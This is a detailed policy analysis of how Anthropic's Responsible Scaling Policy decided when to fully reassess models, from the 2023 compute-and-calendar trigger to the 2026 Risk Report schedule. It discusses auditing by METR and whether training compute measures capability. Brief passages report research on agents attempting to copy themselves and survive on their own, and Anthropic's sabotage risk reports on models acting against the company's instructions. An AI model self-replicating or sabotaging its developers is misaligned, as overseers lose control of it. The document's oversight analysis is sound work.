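Stein-Perlman wanted to be able to tell readers what each company had clearly committed to when he compared them, though he did not expect Anthropic to test too rarely. He also had in mind the LeCun test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher sceptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would be good enough for other companies to adopt, including ones that don't share the concerns behind it.

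A company reluctant to reassess its models could make reassessment less likely under section 3.1 by choosing the test weights that gave the lowest multiple, counting only pretraining gains, and running the preliminary assessment infrequently. Under version 1.0, it could also have chosen a convenient way to measure effective compute and run a minimal set of tests. But it would have had to run some tests every three months, and anyone inside the company could have seen whether it had. That calendar limit was the hardest part of the old rule for such a company to avoid, and Anthropic weakened it.

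Anthropic could have written a firmer sentence with little downside. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the company could always revise the policy, and accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". The three-day delay had also shown that missing a firm deadline need not be a disaster. Anthropic could have tightened the wording in versions 2.1 and 2.2, but left "routinely" unchanged both times.

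### Numbers and judgment

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, made a broader criticism in October 2024, arguing that Anthropic had moved from precise definitions to vague descriptions and was asking the public to trust it instead of making commitments that others could verify. Its main example was the threshold for autonomous AI. Version 2.0 replaced the earlier threshold, a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, with the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work or to speed up AI progress dramatically. SaferAI feared that Anthropic would use the added discretion to put growth ahead of safety as competition increased. It had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience.

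In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman agreed that the new policy was vaguer, but doubted that the old one had ever defined its thresholds precisely, since another passage suggested that the tasks behind the 50% figure were only illustrative. He thought the AI research threshold had become much higher and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard somewhat weaker. He did not think the ASL-3 Security Standard had weakened, and saw no clear weakening of the weapons threshold.

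SaferAI's points concern the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and the safeguards themselves, rather than the reassessment trigger. The trigger is one of the few places where version 2.0 kept numerical thresholds. It kept the fourfold figure and changed three months to six. Effective compute was hard to measure, but it had been just as hard in 2023.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to Anthropic's announcement, attacked the policy's "if-then" promises, which take the form "if a test gives this result, then we will do that". The commenter first claimed that the "if" no longer depended on tests set in advance, and now depended on the personal judgment of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The commenter added that a chief executive has strong commercial reasons to release models.

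Another participant objected that version 1.0 hadn't specified any test in full detail either. The participant added that Amodei and Kaplan would receive a report in which staff had already argued that the model was far enough below the threshold, so their role gave them an extra chance to say no. The commenter withdrew both claims but still held that version 1.0 was at least meant to set conditions that a particular test result would settle, while version 2.0 left the matter to an internal process that outsiders couldn't see. The commenter suspected that Anthropic had always relied on rough judgment of the risk, and was disappointed that it had now written this into the policy.

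The commenter may have conceded too much. In its changelog, Anthropic describes the old approach as "using prespecified evaluations", which the board approved in advance. Anthropic said it dropped them because fixed tests can miss new dangers or turn out stricter than the real danger requires, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

These are good reasons for flexibility about which tests to run, but they don't bear on when to run them, because a set date doesn't become obsolete as the science improves. Stein-Perlman's reasons for changing his mind about security measures don't bear on timing either. He at first disliked the loss of detail about those measures, then decided that nobody yet knew which protections would work best and that committing to specific ones would waste resources. He came to prefer promises about goals and process, though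 he added that strong versions of these need outside auditing.

The complaint about judgment affects the trigger indirectly, because a comprehensive assessment resets both the baseline and the six-month clock. Version 2.0 defines such an assessment largely by what staff must show, such as "a compelling case" that they have mapped the most likely threats. Anthropic decides whether a case is compelling, and therefore whether an assessment counts as comprehensive. If it accepted an inadequate assessment as comprehensive, it would gain another six months before the next one, and the next model would be compared with a higher baseline.

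Amodei and Kaplan's role is also a weaker defence here. It applies to models that have been through full testing, for which both receive a written report. Section 3.1 doesn't require anyone to approve the finding that a model is below the "notably more capable" standard.

The officer's explicit discretion, by contrast, can only lead to more testing, so the clause granting it does not loosen the trigger. A critic may fairly doubt that he will use that discretion.

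### Whether outsiders can check

Stein-Perlman wrote in his critique that a more ambitious policy would involve strong third-party auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that they knew of no third party able to do such an audit, and that METR had disclaimed the role. Anthropic had promised to seek outside experts' feedback on its reports and was funding new evaluators. The employee thought that auditing was not a real option for the moment, so its absence did not reflect a lack of ambition.

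Stein-Perlman disagreed about what had limited METR's evaluation. METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement and without enough access for a proper evaluation, and Anthropic could change both by sharing models before release, giving METR better access and letting it publish its findings.

A member of METR's staff then joined the discussion. METR was short of capacity and couldn't promise to test every leading company's models at short notice. It also didn't want to discourage new auditors or give the false impression that it officially oversaw the companies. But the staff member thought getting companies to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. The staff member also suggested forms of oversight that take less work, such as reviewing a company's test plans, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing a METR employee inside the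 company to observe.

These lighter forms would help a lot with the trigger. A reviewer would need to know when the last comprehensive assessment ended, which model it covered, when staff ran preliminary assessments since then, and what multiple of effective compute they found. Most of this is ordinary record-keeping, and none of it would help anyone build a weapon. Competitors might learn something about Anthropic's training methods from the multiple, but the company could show it to a reviewer in confidence.

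Anthropic promised that, about once a year, an outside party would review whether it had kept the policy's main procedural commitments, and that review could have covered all this. It would not assess whether the company's conclusions about risk were right. On this schedule, the first outside review was due around October 2025. Anthropic expected to adjust the list of items to be reviewed, because nobody had yet done such a review for a policy of this kind. It also promised more frequent internal reviews.

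No published findings from this review have come to light, and Anthropic reports none on its page of policy updates, which runs to May 2026. There is one sign that some kind of review took place. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, mentions in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that Anthropic had shared information about the use of its reporting system in an "RSP review with METR". That could be the promised review, since the reporting system is one of the policy's procedural commitments. But AIWI gives no findings and doesn't say whether METR looked at when Anthropic tests its models.

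Anthropic did not necessarily break a promise, because it committed to commissioning the review but not specifically to publishing it. But the public can't learn from an unpublished review whether the company ran its tests on time. The only published check on timing is still the first-year review, which Anthropic carried out itself under version 1.0. That review found that the company had missed a deadline, though by only three days, so this kind of check can be useful.

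If staff decide that a model needs no full test, Anthropic's other disclosure promises don't require it to publish the decision or the reasons for it. It promised to publish summaries of its Capability Reports when it deployed a model, but those reports follow comprehensive assessments. It also shared its assessment methods with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and some independent experts, while noting that this did not mean they endorsed the methods.

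According to AIWI, reports of suspected breaches go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president. An employee who thought a model was overdue for full testing would therefore normally complain to the person who could have ordered the tests. Anthropic expanded the reporting channels in early 2026 and added a way to ask informally about possible violations.

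Outside access improved after 2024. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carrying out sabotage that could lead to catastrophe, and that this conclusion would hold for future models within a stated scope. A stated scope gives the company another way to decide when a new assessment is due, because it specifies in advance which later models the old argument covers and the company can reassess when a model falls outside that range.

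METR (2026) later reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. It published an original review and an updated one, which anticipated revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version of the report. This is much closer to the auditing that the Anthropic employee had thought unavailable in 2024, and it supports the METR staff member's view that access was the main obstacle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now includes a section on how the company chooses external reviewers of its Risk Reports and what access they get. But METR's two reviews examined arguments about risk, which can be sound even if Anthropic makes them too late.

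Public scorecards are less informative about the trigger. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's summer index with a C+. The reviewers accused Anthropic and three other companies of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. The institute also found that the companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. These criticisms concern what a company does once a model is dangerous and who checks its work, so a company could improve on both and still test too late.

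Graders of this kind also depend partly on what companies choose to tell them. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invited each company to describe its practices for the review panel. The panel would find it hard to check an answer about test dates without the underlying records.

### Which charges hold

Judging by the text alone, Anthropic loosened the trigger's time limit. Full tests can come less often, the deadline for finishing them is softer, and the check that starts them has no fixed date. The text doesn't support Hubinger's claim that the policy already required a round every six months, although the claim probably describes what Anthropic meant to do.

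The criticism that Anthropic replaced numbers with judgment is mostly wrong about the trigger, whether or not it is right about the capability thresholds and safeguards. It is right about the trigger only when it comes to what counts as a comprehensive assessment.

The rest depends on what Anthropic did. Its defence of the longer interval is sound if the teams used the time to build better tests, and the vagueness of "routinely" is harmless if staff checked often, as Stein-Perlman expected them to. Anthropic could settle much of the question of how often staff checked by publishing a short list of assessment dates and baseline models, which wouldn't reveal anything dangerous.

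## Whether training compute still tracks capability

The six-month limit exists because effective compute doesn't count the improvements engineers make to a model after pretraining. If most new capability now comes from those improvements, a fourfold rise in effective compute is a poor indicator of when to test, however carefully Anthropic measures it.

### What Anthropic has said

In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic conceded that it had no metric for these later gains and was still researching how to include them in an overall measure. It also said it might one day replace effective compute.

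Anthropic admitted that its measure was incomplete and provisional, but it did not say that training compute had stopped tracking capability. In the same document's glossary, it still called the number of operations "one indicator" of a model's computational complexity and, indirectly, of what the model might be able to do.

The announcement that Anthropic published with version 2.0 doesn't mention effective compute. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic came close to saying that compute does track capability. It thought the lack of a proven sixfold buffer posed minimal risk for the time being because "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale". If that's true, scale is a useful guide to capability. Anthropic offered no evidence that improvements are smooth, and added that it might need numerical predictions in the future.

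Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) mentions effective compute only in its changelog entry for 2024. The 2024 version had set the capability threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research at about 1,000x growth in effective compute within a year. The 2026 version sets it at two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. The pace is the same, since 1,000x is roughly two years of growth at 35x a year, but Anthropic no longer expresses it in compute. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities.

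None of Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite concerns compute. Anthropic wrote that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the highest safety requirements alone. It also wrote that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023 but could now browse the web, run code and operate computers, and that each new capability had brought new risks. It didn't say how much of this change came from pretraining and how much from later work.

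Anthropic now seems to compare its models mainly by their test results. For example, its Transparency Hub describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most of the company's tests. This suggests that Anthropic has lost interest in compute as a measure of capability, but it has not reported this as a finding or explained why.

### The argument against a compute trigger

A stronger case against compute than the one Anthropic made would run like this:

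1. Full testing should be due when a model's dangerous abilities have risen.
2. Much of the rise now comes from finetuning, from longer reasoning at run time (when the model is answering a question), and from tools.
3. Measures of training compute miss these gains.
4. The trigger therefore needs something other than training compute.

The opening premise has the right goal, but Anthropic can't follow it literally. To know that a model's dangerous abilities had risen, staff would already have to do much of the work that the trigger is supposed to schedule. That work can be very slow. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks and found that stronger models become available before such studies end.

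The company therefore needs a substitute that is quick to check. Any substitute will sometimes be wrong, and the argument matters because, if it is right, the errors will be of the more harmful kind, in which danger increases and no one checks for it.

### How much ability comes after pretraining

Anthropic's estimate that the industry progressed by 35x a year can be used to work out roughly how much of that progress came from training compute. The estimate multiplies three factors, so their contributions are fairly compared by their logarithms. Raw compute then accounts for about 40% of progress, algorithms for 29% and post-training for 31%. The 3x figure for post-training is informal. If it was really 2x, post-training's share falls to 22%, and if it was 5x, the share rises to about 40%.

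On these numbers, post-training contributed a great deal to progress, but pretraining contributed more. The estimate stops in early 2024, and the balance may have shifted since. OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute figures, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the older GPT-4.5. If that estimate is right, raw compute fell while capability rose.

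More detailed evidence comes from Davidson and colleagues, who looked for cases in which a smaller model with some enhancement beat a larger model without it. The ratio between the two models' training compute is then a minimum for what the enhancement was worth. Several of their examples involve extra computation at run time:

| Technique | What the researchers observed | Worth in training compute | Run-time computation |
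|---|---|---|---|
| Write 100 solutions to a maths problem and submit the one that a finetuned checker rates highest | A model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion | More than 26x | 200x |
| Write a million candidate programs instead of a thousand | A model with 300 million parameters beat one with 9 billion | More than 100x | 1,000x |
| Search through many versions of a program, testing and revising each | GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with simple prompting | More than 10x | About 80x |

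A user who increases run-time computation a thousandfold pays for it only on the questions that need it. Davidson and colleagues point out that running a model for one person costs very little compared with training it. Someone who wanted help with a single dangerous problem could afford the extra computation, even though a company with millions of customers might not be able to afford it for all of them.

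These gains also depend on recognising good answers. In the programming example, the system ran its candidate programs on sample tests and threw out the ones that failed, but nobody can check a million laboratory protocols that way. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could train a checker on instructions for biological experiments, but the results in mathematics and programming don't show how well this would work.

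The estimates have other weaknesses, several of which push the numbers up. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their technique does best. In some comparisons, the larger model had a poor balance of size and training data, so extra compute looked less useful than it is. Davidson and colleagues think this inflated their figure of more than 9x for step-by-step reasoning, and they got much lower figures from a different set of models. They also warn that the value of a technique can change with the size of the model, so a result from 2023 may not apply to a current model.

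Some techniques help with only one kind of task. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved people's ratings of how well it followed them by as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it brought no gain on many standard language tests.

A large multiple can also correspond to a small change in score. In one experiment, researchers trained a checker on whether each step of a mathematical solution was correct, instead of only the final answer, and the score rose by about 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times the pretraining compute of a smaller one had scored 20 points higher. If every point requires the same multiple, the 8-point gain corresponds to 200^(8/20), or about 8x. On that test, a gain of just over 5 points would exceed the fourfold threshold.

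In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that some of its tests lacked standard techniques that might have drawn out "slightly better model performance". The improvement in scores may well have been slight, but measured in compute, it could have been as large as the change Anthropic had chosen to trigger a full assessment.

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks, and the examples closer to dangerous skills are mixed. Davidson and colleagues describe a team that connected several copies of GPT-4 to the web, technical manuals and a laboratory robot. Given a short request, the system could look up a procedure, write the code to run the robot and make several chemical substances. The team gained this ability without training a larger model. Another group built four kinds of software agent and tested whether they could copy themselves and survive on their own. The agents could generally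 do the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files, but none managed the harder ones. Tools helped a lot where the underlying model was already good enough, but couldn't make up for its weaknesses elsewhere.

### What a measure of compute misses

Whether compute reflects these gains depends on how it is measured. A count of training operations misses nearly all of them. Teaching a small model to use tools improved its results on some tests as much as increasing training compute more than 20x would have. It took only about 0.1% as much compute as pretraining, so the count would rise only to 1.001x its previous value. The count also excludes computation at run time.

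Effective compute also reflects improvements made after pretraining, at least when testers infer it from performance. On the invented coding test from earlier, the reference models gain 10 points for every fourfold increase in compute. Suppose engineers leave the pretrained model alone but improve its finetuning and let it reason for longer, and the finished product's score rises from 50% to 65%. Wherever those 15 points came from, they count as one and a half fourfold increases, or 4^1.5 = 8x the effective compute.

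The findings about post-training are therefore evidence against using raw compute to measure capability, but not against effective compute in general. Davidson and colleagues express their results in units of training compute, which they consider a good proxy for capability. Citing those results to show that compute is meaningless would require explaining why it still works as a unit in their paper.

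This is a good defence of the concept, but it doesn't justify Anthropic's rule in version 2.0, which counts only the *pretrained* model. In the example, that model's multiple is still 1x. Even if staff tested the finished product, averaging could hide the gain. If coding is one of five equally weighted areas and the other four stay the same, the 8x becomes about 1.5x.

Anthropic could have repaired much of this by testing finished models and looking at each important subject separately. It would have had to settle some further details:

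- **Run-time limits.** A model that may reason for an hour will score higher than the same model with a minute. The testers would need to give the old and new models the same budget, and to raise it for both as longer reasoning became affordable. Otherwise they would miss the gain or mistake a bigger budget for a better model.
- **Tasks that need tools.** A language model without tools can't browse the web, however much compute went into training it. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the conversion into compute has no meaning in such cases. For a trigger, the cautious choice would be to treat a new ability of this kind as a reason for full testing.
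- **Thin data.** Davidson and colleagues calculated that one agent's gain on a question-answering test was worth about 400x, but they had only two models from which to draw the curve and called the estimate very uncertain. A safety team could live with errors of that sort if they mostly led to extra tests.

A harder problem is that models outgrow the tests, which makes effective-compute multiples unreliable near the top of a test's scale. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. Biology is one of the subjects where a missed improvement could do the most harm. Harder tests would help, but they have to be ready before the next model arrives.

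### What training compute is still good for

Unlike a test score, training compute has no maximum value. Developers can also estimate it before there is a model to test, because they choose the model's size and the amount of training data before training starts. They can use that estimate to book experts, prepare difficult tests and decide when to check the model during training.

Pretraining also tends to improve a model at many things at once, while most enhancements are narrower. A large increase in compute is therefore a sign that the model may have improved at skills nobody has yet written a test for. An average of coding and science scores is a sign of this only if we assume that other skills improve along with coding and science.

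Compute can also indicate how much a model might later improve. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from enhancements than smaller ones. For example, step-by-step reasoning helps large models more, and small models struggled to learn to use tools. If two models have similar scores today, the one with more pretraining might improve much more when engineers find a new technique, and a company that looks only at current scores would miss this.

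Finally, operations are easy to count. Anthropic's engineers can add them up from the size of the model and its training data, or from the computers' records, without choosing any weights or drawing a reference curve. Two reviewers with the same records should get nearly the same answer, so a manager under pressure would find it hard to argue a model down from 4.1x to 3.9x.

That advantage is much smaller for the public. In version 3.0, Anthropic lists a model's architecture, cost and size among the details that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports must keep confidential. An auditor could check the count, but readers would have to trust the auditor.

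A limit based on raw compute would also need to be lower than 4x, because raw compute doesn't include gains from better algorithms. On Anthropic's industry-wide figures, raw compute takes about eleven and a half months to grow fourfold. Algorithms would improve by a factor of about 2.7 in that time, so effective compute would grow by nearly 11x. To match a fourfold rise in effective compute, the limit on raw compute would need to be about 2.2x, or between 1.9x and 2.7x on Ho and colleagues' range for algorithmic progress. That range may be too narrow for the largest models if *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that the value of some improvements depends heavily on scale.

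Even a lower threshold would not trigger reassessment of a model like GPT-5 if, as Epoch AI estimates, it was trained with less compute than its predecessor. When a company trains a better model with less compute, it won't reach any threshold based on an increase in compute.

### Compute thresholds in law

Regulators rely on raw compute more than Anthropic does. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is fixed, while Anthropic's trigger measures change from one model to the next. A fixed threshold can separate the few developers at the frontier from everyone else, but it doesn't help a company decide when to repeat its tests if all its new models are well above the threshold.

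A government can't run a week of tests on every model in the world, so it needs a way to choose which ones to examine. Training compute is useful for this because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $30 million to $90 million. If authorities monitored large collections of AI chips, they could identify the biggest training runs and regulate them.

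But the same authorities would miss cheap improvements to an existing model. Davidson and colleagues conclude that governments should extend rules about training to cover post-training enhancements and the way companies deploy their models. They don't suggest that governments stop using compute as a measure. Anthropic has less excuse than a regulator for relying on compute as a rough substitute for capability, because it can test its own models whenever it likes and knows when its engineers have found a new technique.

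### Combining compute with other signals

The argument concludes that the trigger needs something besides compute, which was never really in dispute. Anthropic set a time limit in 2023 for this reason and lengthened it in 2024. Whether the six-month limit and an officer's discretion are enough remains an open question.

Davidson and colleagues, whose paper Anthropic linked to, also advise developers to use the best available enhancements in their tests and to treat the results as a lower bound on what a model can do. They suggest adding a safety buffer and give Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Ten months after the paper came out, Anthropic used it to explain the six-month clause and dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision.

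The requirement that replaced the buffer covers only "widely accessible" enhancements, by which Anthropic meant techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without elaborate custom infrastructure or confidential information. That limit is sensible when the concern is a thief or a malicious customer, but it excludes techniques that Anthropic's engineers have developed and kept secret, which could make a model much more capable inside the company. Such a technique would count toward the six months, but however powerful it was, it wouldn't bring the next assessment forward unless the officer intervened.

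A better rule would also require full testing if the finished model showed a jump in capability in a single high-risk subject, gained a new kind of tool use, or was trained with much more raw compute. Anthropic could limit the work spent on false alarms by starting each assessment with the subject that triggered it and testing the rest only if the results were worrying.

Staff should treat a large increase in effective compute as one reason to test a model, but they should never skip testing because the increase is small. If the multiple for the pretrained model is 1x, the product may have hardly changed, or all of its improvement may have come after pretraining, and staff can't tell which without testing the finished model.

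## How the standard was applied in 2025 and replaced in 2026

The "notably more capable" standard was in force from October 15, 2024, to February 24, 2026. During those sixteen months Anthropic revised other parts of the policy twice and released every Claude model from the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.6. It then dropped the standard and moved to a schedule of public reports.

### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

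Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept version 2.0's wording of the trigger. In version 2.1, Anthropic still called the tracking of effective compute an open research question, so it apparently hadn't settled on a method after five and a half months of using the rule.

Version 2.1 made the full assessment larger. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction, and split its AI research threshold in two. Staff had to map the likely threats for every threshold, so each model that met the trigger required more work.

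Version 2.1 suggests that the trigger still applied once a model had safeguards stronger than the ASL-2 Standard, since a passage after section 3.1 allows Anthropic to train more capable models while "conducting preliminary and comprehensive assessments as before". Section 3.1 alone could be read to mean that the trigger lapsed for such models, because Anthropic wrote it for models under the ASL-2 Standard and said routine testing was meant to confirm that ASL-2 was still enough.

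In both versions, Anthropic promised to publish its plans for current and future comprehensive assessments, and expected to post updates at least every six to twelve months. These updates could have shown outsiders which models it had fully tested and when. But in May 2026, Anthropic's page of policy updates had no schedule for these assessments. In the page's passage on planned assessments, which dates from October 2024, Anthropic promised more about methods "in the near future".

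### Releases under the old trigger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025. In the system card addendum, it restated both clauses of the standard and reported that Opus 4.1 met neither relative to Claude Opus 4, released on May 22. Anthropic concluded that the policy required no new tests, but voluntarily ran automated tests to track the model's progress and check its own assumptions about safety.

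This is clearer than anything Anthropic published about the October 2024 model because it names the baseline and addresses both clauses, but it still gives no multiple. The conclusion is plausible, since only 75 days separated the two releases. At the industry-wide pace of 35x a year, effective compute would grow about 2.1x in that time.

Staff have to run automated tests in risk-relevant domains to find out whether a model meets the test clause. Anthropic's voluntary contribution was therefore limited to any tests it ran beyond these and to publishing the results.

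The table compares release dates with the six-month limit. Anthropic stated the baseline only for Opus 4.1. The other baselines assume that Anthropic had fully assessed the named model, or had finished an unpublished round in September 2024. Release dates are only a rough guide, because an assessment normally ends before the model comes out.

| Model | Release | Baseline | Time since baseline | Six months reached? |
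|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | September 2024 round (assumed) | About 5 months | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (assumed) | 2.9 months | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (stated) | 2.5 months | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (assumed) | 4.3 months | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 15, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (assumed) | 4.8 months | No |
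| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (assumed) | 6.1 months | Yes, by two days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 (assumed) | 2.4 months | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 17, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 (assumed) | 2.8 months | No |

On these assumptions, the calendar clause required a full assessment once in a year of releases. Anthropic released large models so often that, as long as it fully tested each one, the six-month clock kept restarting. Any other full assessment therefore had to result from the test clause, the officer's discretion or Anthropic's own choice.

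Whether the six-month clause applied to a model depends on which earlier model is used as the baseline. If Anthropic counted its tests of Sonnet 4.5 as a comprehensive assessment, Opus 4.5 came out less than two months into a new six-month period, rather than just after the end of the one that began with Opus 4. If Anthropic never fully assessed Opus 4.5, the clause applied to both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which came out more than eight months after Opus 4.

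The amount of testing Anthropic did on Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't depend only on the calendar. Anthropic tested six snapshots from different stages of development, including versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It did this even though version 2.0 had dropped the explicit duty to run full tests in the middle of training and the six-month limit was, on the most likely baseline, still about a month away.

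### A second rule for sabotage reports

When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic in effect added another trigger by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". These reports analyze the danger that a model might act against the company's interests or instructions.

The reason was that the existing process had become hard to rely on. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals in any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not reached that level. But it admitted that making such judgments confidently required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 anyway.

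Anthropic described that report as consistent with its promise, so it presumably judged that Opus 4.6 clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, which had come out less than three months earlier. That judgment doesn't establish whether Opus 4.6 was "notably more capable" under section 3.1, because a model can be clearly better than its predecessor at 2x or 3x effective compute.

The baseline in this promise is fixed at Opus 4.5, so a later model only slightly better than Opus 4.6 would still be clearly better than the baseline and would need its own report. That makes the promise stricter than a rule whose baseline rises with each new assessment, although it depends entirely on what Anthropic considers clearly better. Section 3.1 led to internal tests, whereas this promise leads to a public risk analysis. Version 3.0 of the policy adopted the same approach two weeks later.

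### The timing rules in version 3.0

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the preliminary assessment, the comprehensive assessment and the "notably more capable" standard. In their place it promised to publish Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models, the protections in place and its reasons for continuing. The timing rules have three parts:

- **Regular reports.** Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each covers all its publicly deployed models, plus any internal models that it determines could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Internal models that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research always count.
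- **Public releases between reports.** If Anthropic releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any model in its latest Risk Report, it publishes a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis.
- **Internal models between reports.** Anthropic publishes the same kind of discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model falls within the scope of a Risk Report.

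Version 3.0 sets a firmer schedule than the old policy, with a maximum of six months between reports, and anyone can see whether a report has appeared. The word "routinely" in the old policy left room for longer gaps, and in 2024 Stein-Perlman had wanted Anthropic to promise a full assessment at least every six months. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another by August 17. If the first came out with the policy on February 24, the second was just inside the limit.

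However, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report within six months, rather than complete a new round of full testing. The report must include the results of capability and alignment tests for each model in scope, but Anthropic set no limit on how old those results can be. Suppose it tests a model at release in March and engineers then find much better ways of using it. Staff would have had to test the model fully again by September under the old rule. Now they could publish a September report that relies on the March results, as long as they could defend its conclusions about risk.

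Version 3.0 also loosens the requirements for the tests, though Anthropic may still test as thoroughly as before. Previously, a comprehensive assessment had to include versions of the model without safety training, and at least basic finetuning to bring out its abilities. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability tests, but doesn't mention elicitation outside the changelog. For an update between reports, the policy requires only a published discussion.

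The new rules apply when Anthropic deploys a model, publicly or internally. Unlike the 2023 policy, they do not require staff to check a model during training.

The policy also no longer has a clause that specifically lets the Responsible Scaling Officer order a full assessment of a model that doesn't meet the other conditions, though the officer still approves decisions about development and deployment and interprets the policy. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report. This is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but the reviewers would examine an existing report, and the clause doesn't require new tests.

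### Changes up to version 3.4

According to the changelog in the current policy, Anthropic refined its approach to updates between reports in version 3.3 and introduced coverage dates in version 3.4. The table compares the wording of version 3.0 with the current wording.

| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Every 3–6 months | Every 3–6 months |
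| Date that a report describes | Publication | A coverage date up to 30 days before publication |
| Internal models in a report | Those that could pose significant risks beyond the public models | Those whose misalignment or automated-research risks could significantly exceed those of models in a prior report |
| Update on a public release | The model is significantly more capable than any in the most recent report | The model is significantly more capable than all those whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
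| Update on an internal model | Within 30 days of determining that it is in scope | Within 30 days of determining that its misalignment or automated-research risks could significantly exceed those of all models already analysed |

The coverage date allows a longer wait than the six-month maximum under version 3.0. If Anthropic publishes a report on July 31 that covers its models as of July 1, a model released on July 2 is left out, and the next report isn't due until the end of January, almost seven months after the release. Anthropic explained that it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than the system cards it publishes with new models, and that a coverage date saves staff from adding very recent developments at short notice. This resembles its 2024 argument that frequent deadlines make for worse tests, but a 30-day delay is much easier to justify than doubling the interval.

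Replacing "any" with "all" makes the comparison clearer. A literal reader could have taken the older wording to require an update whenever a new model beat the weakest one in the report, which Anthropic surely didn't mean.

The wider baseline matters more. A new public model now needs a fresh risk analysis only if it is more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in a Risk Report, a system card "or other public artifact". This avoids repeating the analysis for a model that is no more capable than one Anthropic has recently covered. It also keeps small upgrades from adding up unnoticed, because models released without an analysis don't enter the baseline, and the next model is still compared with those Anthropic did analyse.

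But Anthropic doesn't specify how thorough an analysis must be to count, so a few paragraphs in a system card might be enough to raise the baseline. The wording about public releases also joins three kinds of risk (chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, and automated research) with "or". Taken literally, this means an analysis of any one of them puts a model in the baseline. Suppose Anthropic analyses a new model only for misalignment, then releases another of about the same ability that it has tuned for biology. The second model isn't significantly more capable than the first, so no update is due, even though nobody has published an analysis of either model's biological risks. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this, and could prevent it by requiring a separate analysis of each risk.

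For internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic *determines* that the risk is significantly higher, and there is no deadline for making that determination. This is weaker than version 2.0, which started the month for testing when a model reached the standard, whether or not anyone had checked. A company that was slow to decide could use an internal model for months without having to publish an explanation before the next regular report.

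These rules no longer include a compute multiple, but one appears in a footnote to version 3.4. Anthropic uses it there to illustrate the capability threshold for automated AI research, which concerns a doubling in the rate of AI progress. If a normal year brings 3x as much compute and 3x better algorithms, the "effective scaleup" is 9x, so two years' progress in one year would mean 9 × 9, or 81x. These figures are only an example, and they exclude post-training enhancements, which Anthropic had included in its old estimate of 35x a year. The policy has no such example for "significantly more capable".

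Anthropic has thus used "notably", "clearly" and "significantly" for much the same purpose within two years. Only "notably" came with a number.

### Mid-tier models and the capability frontier

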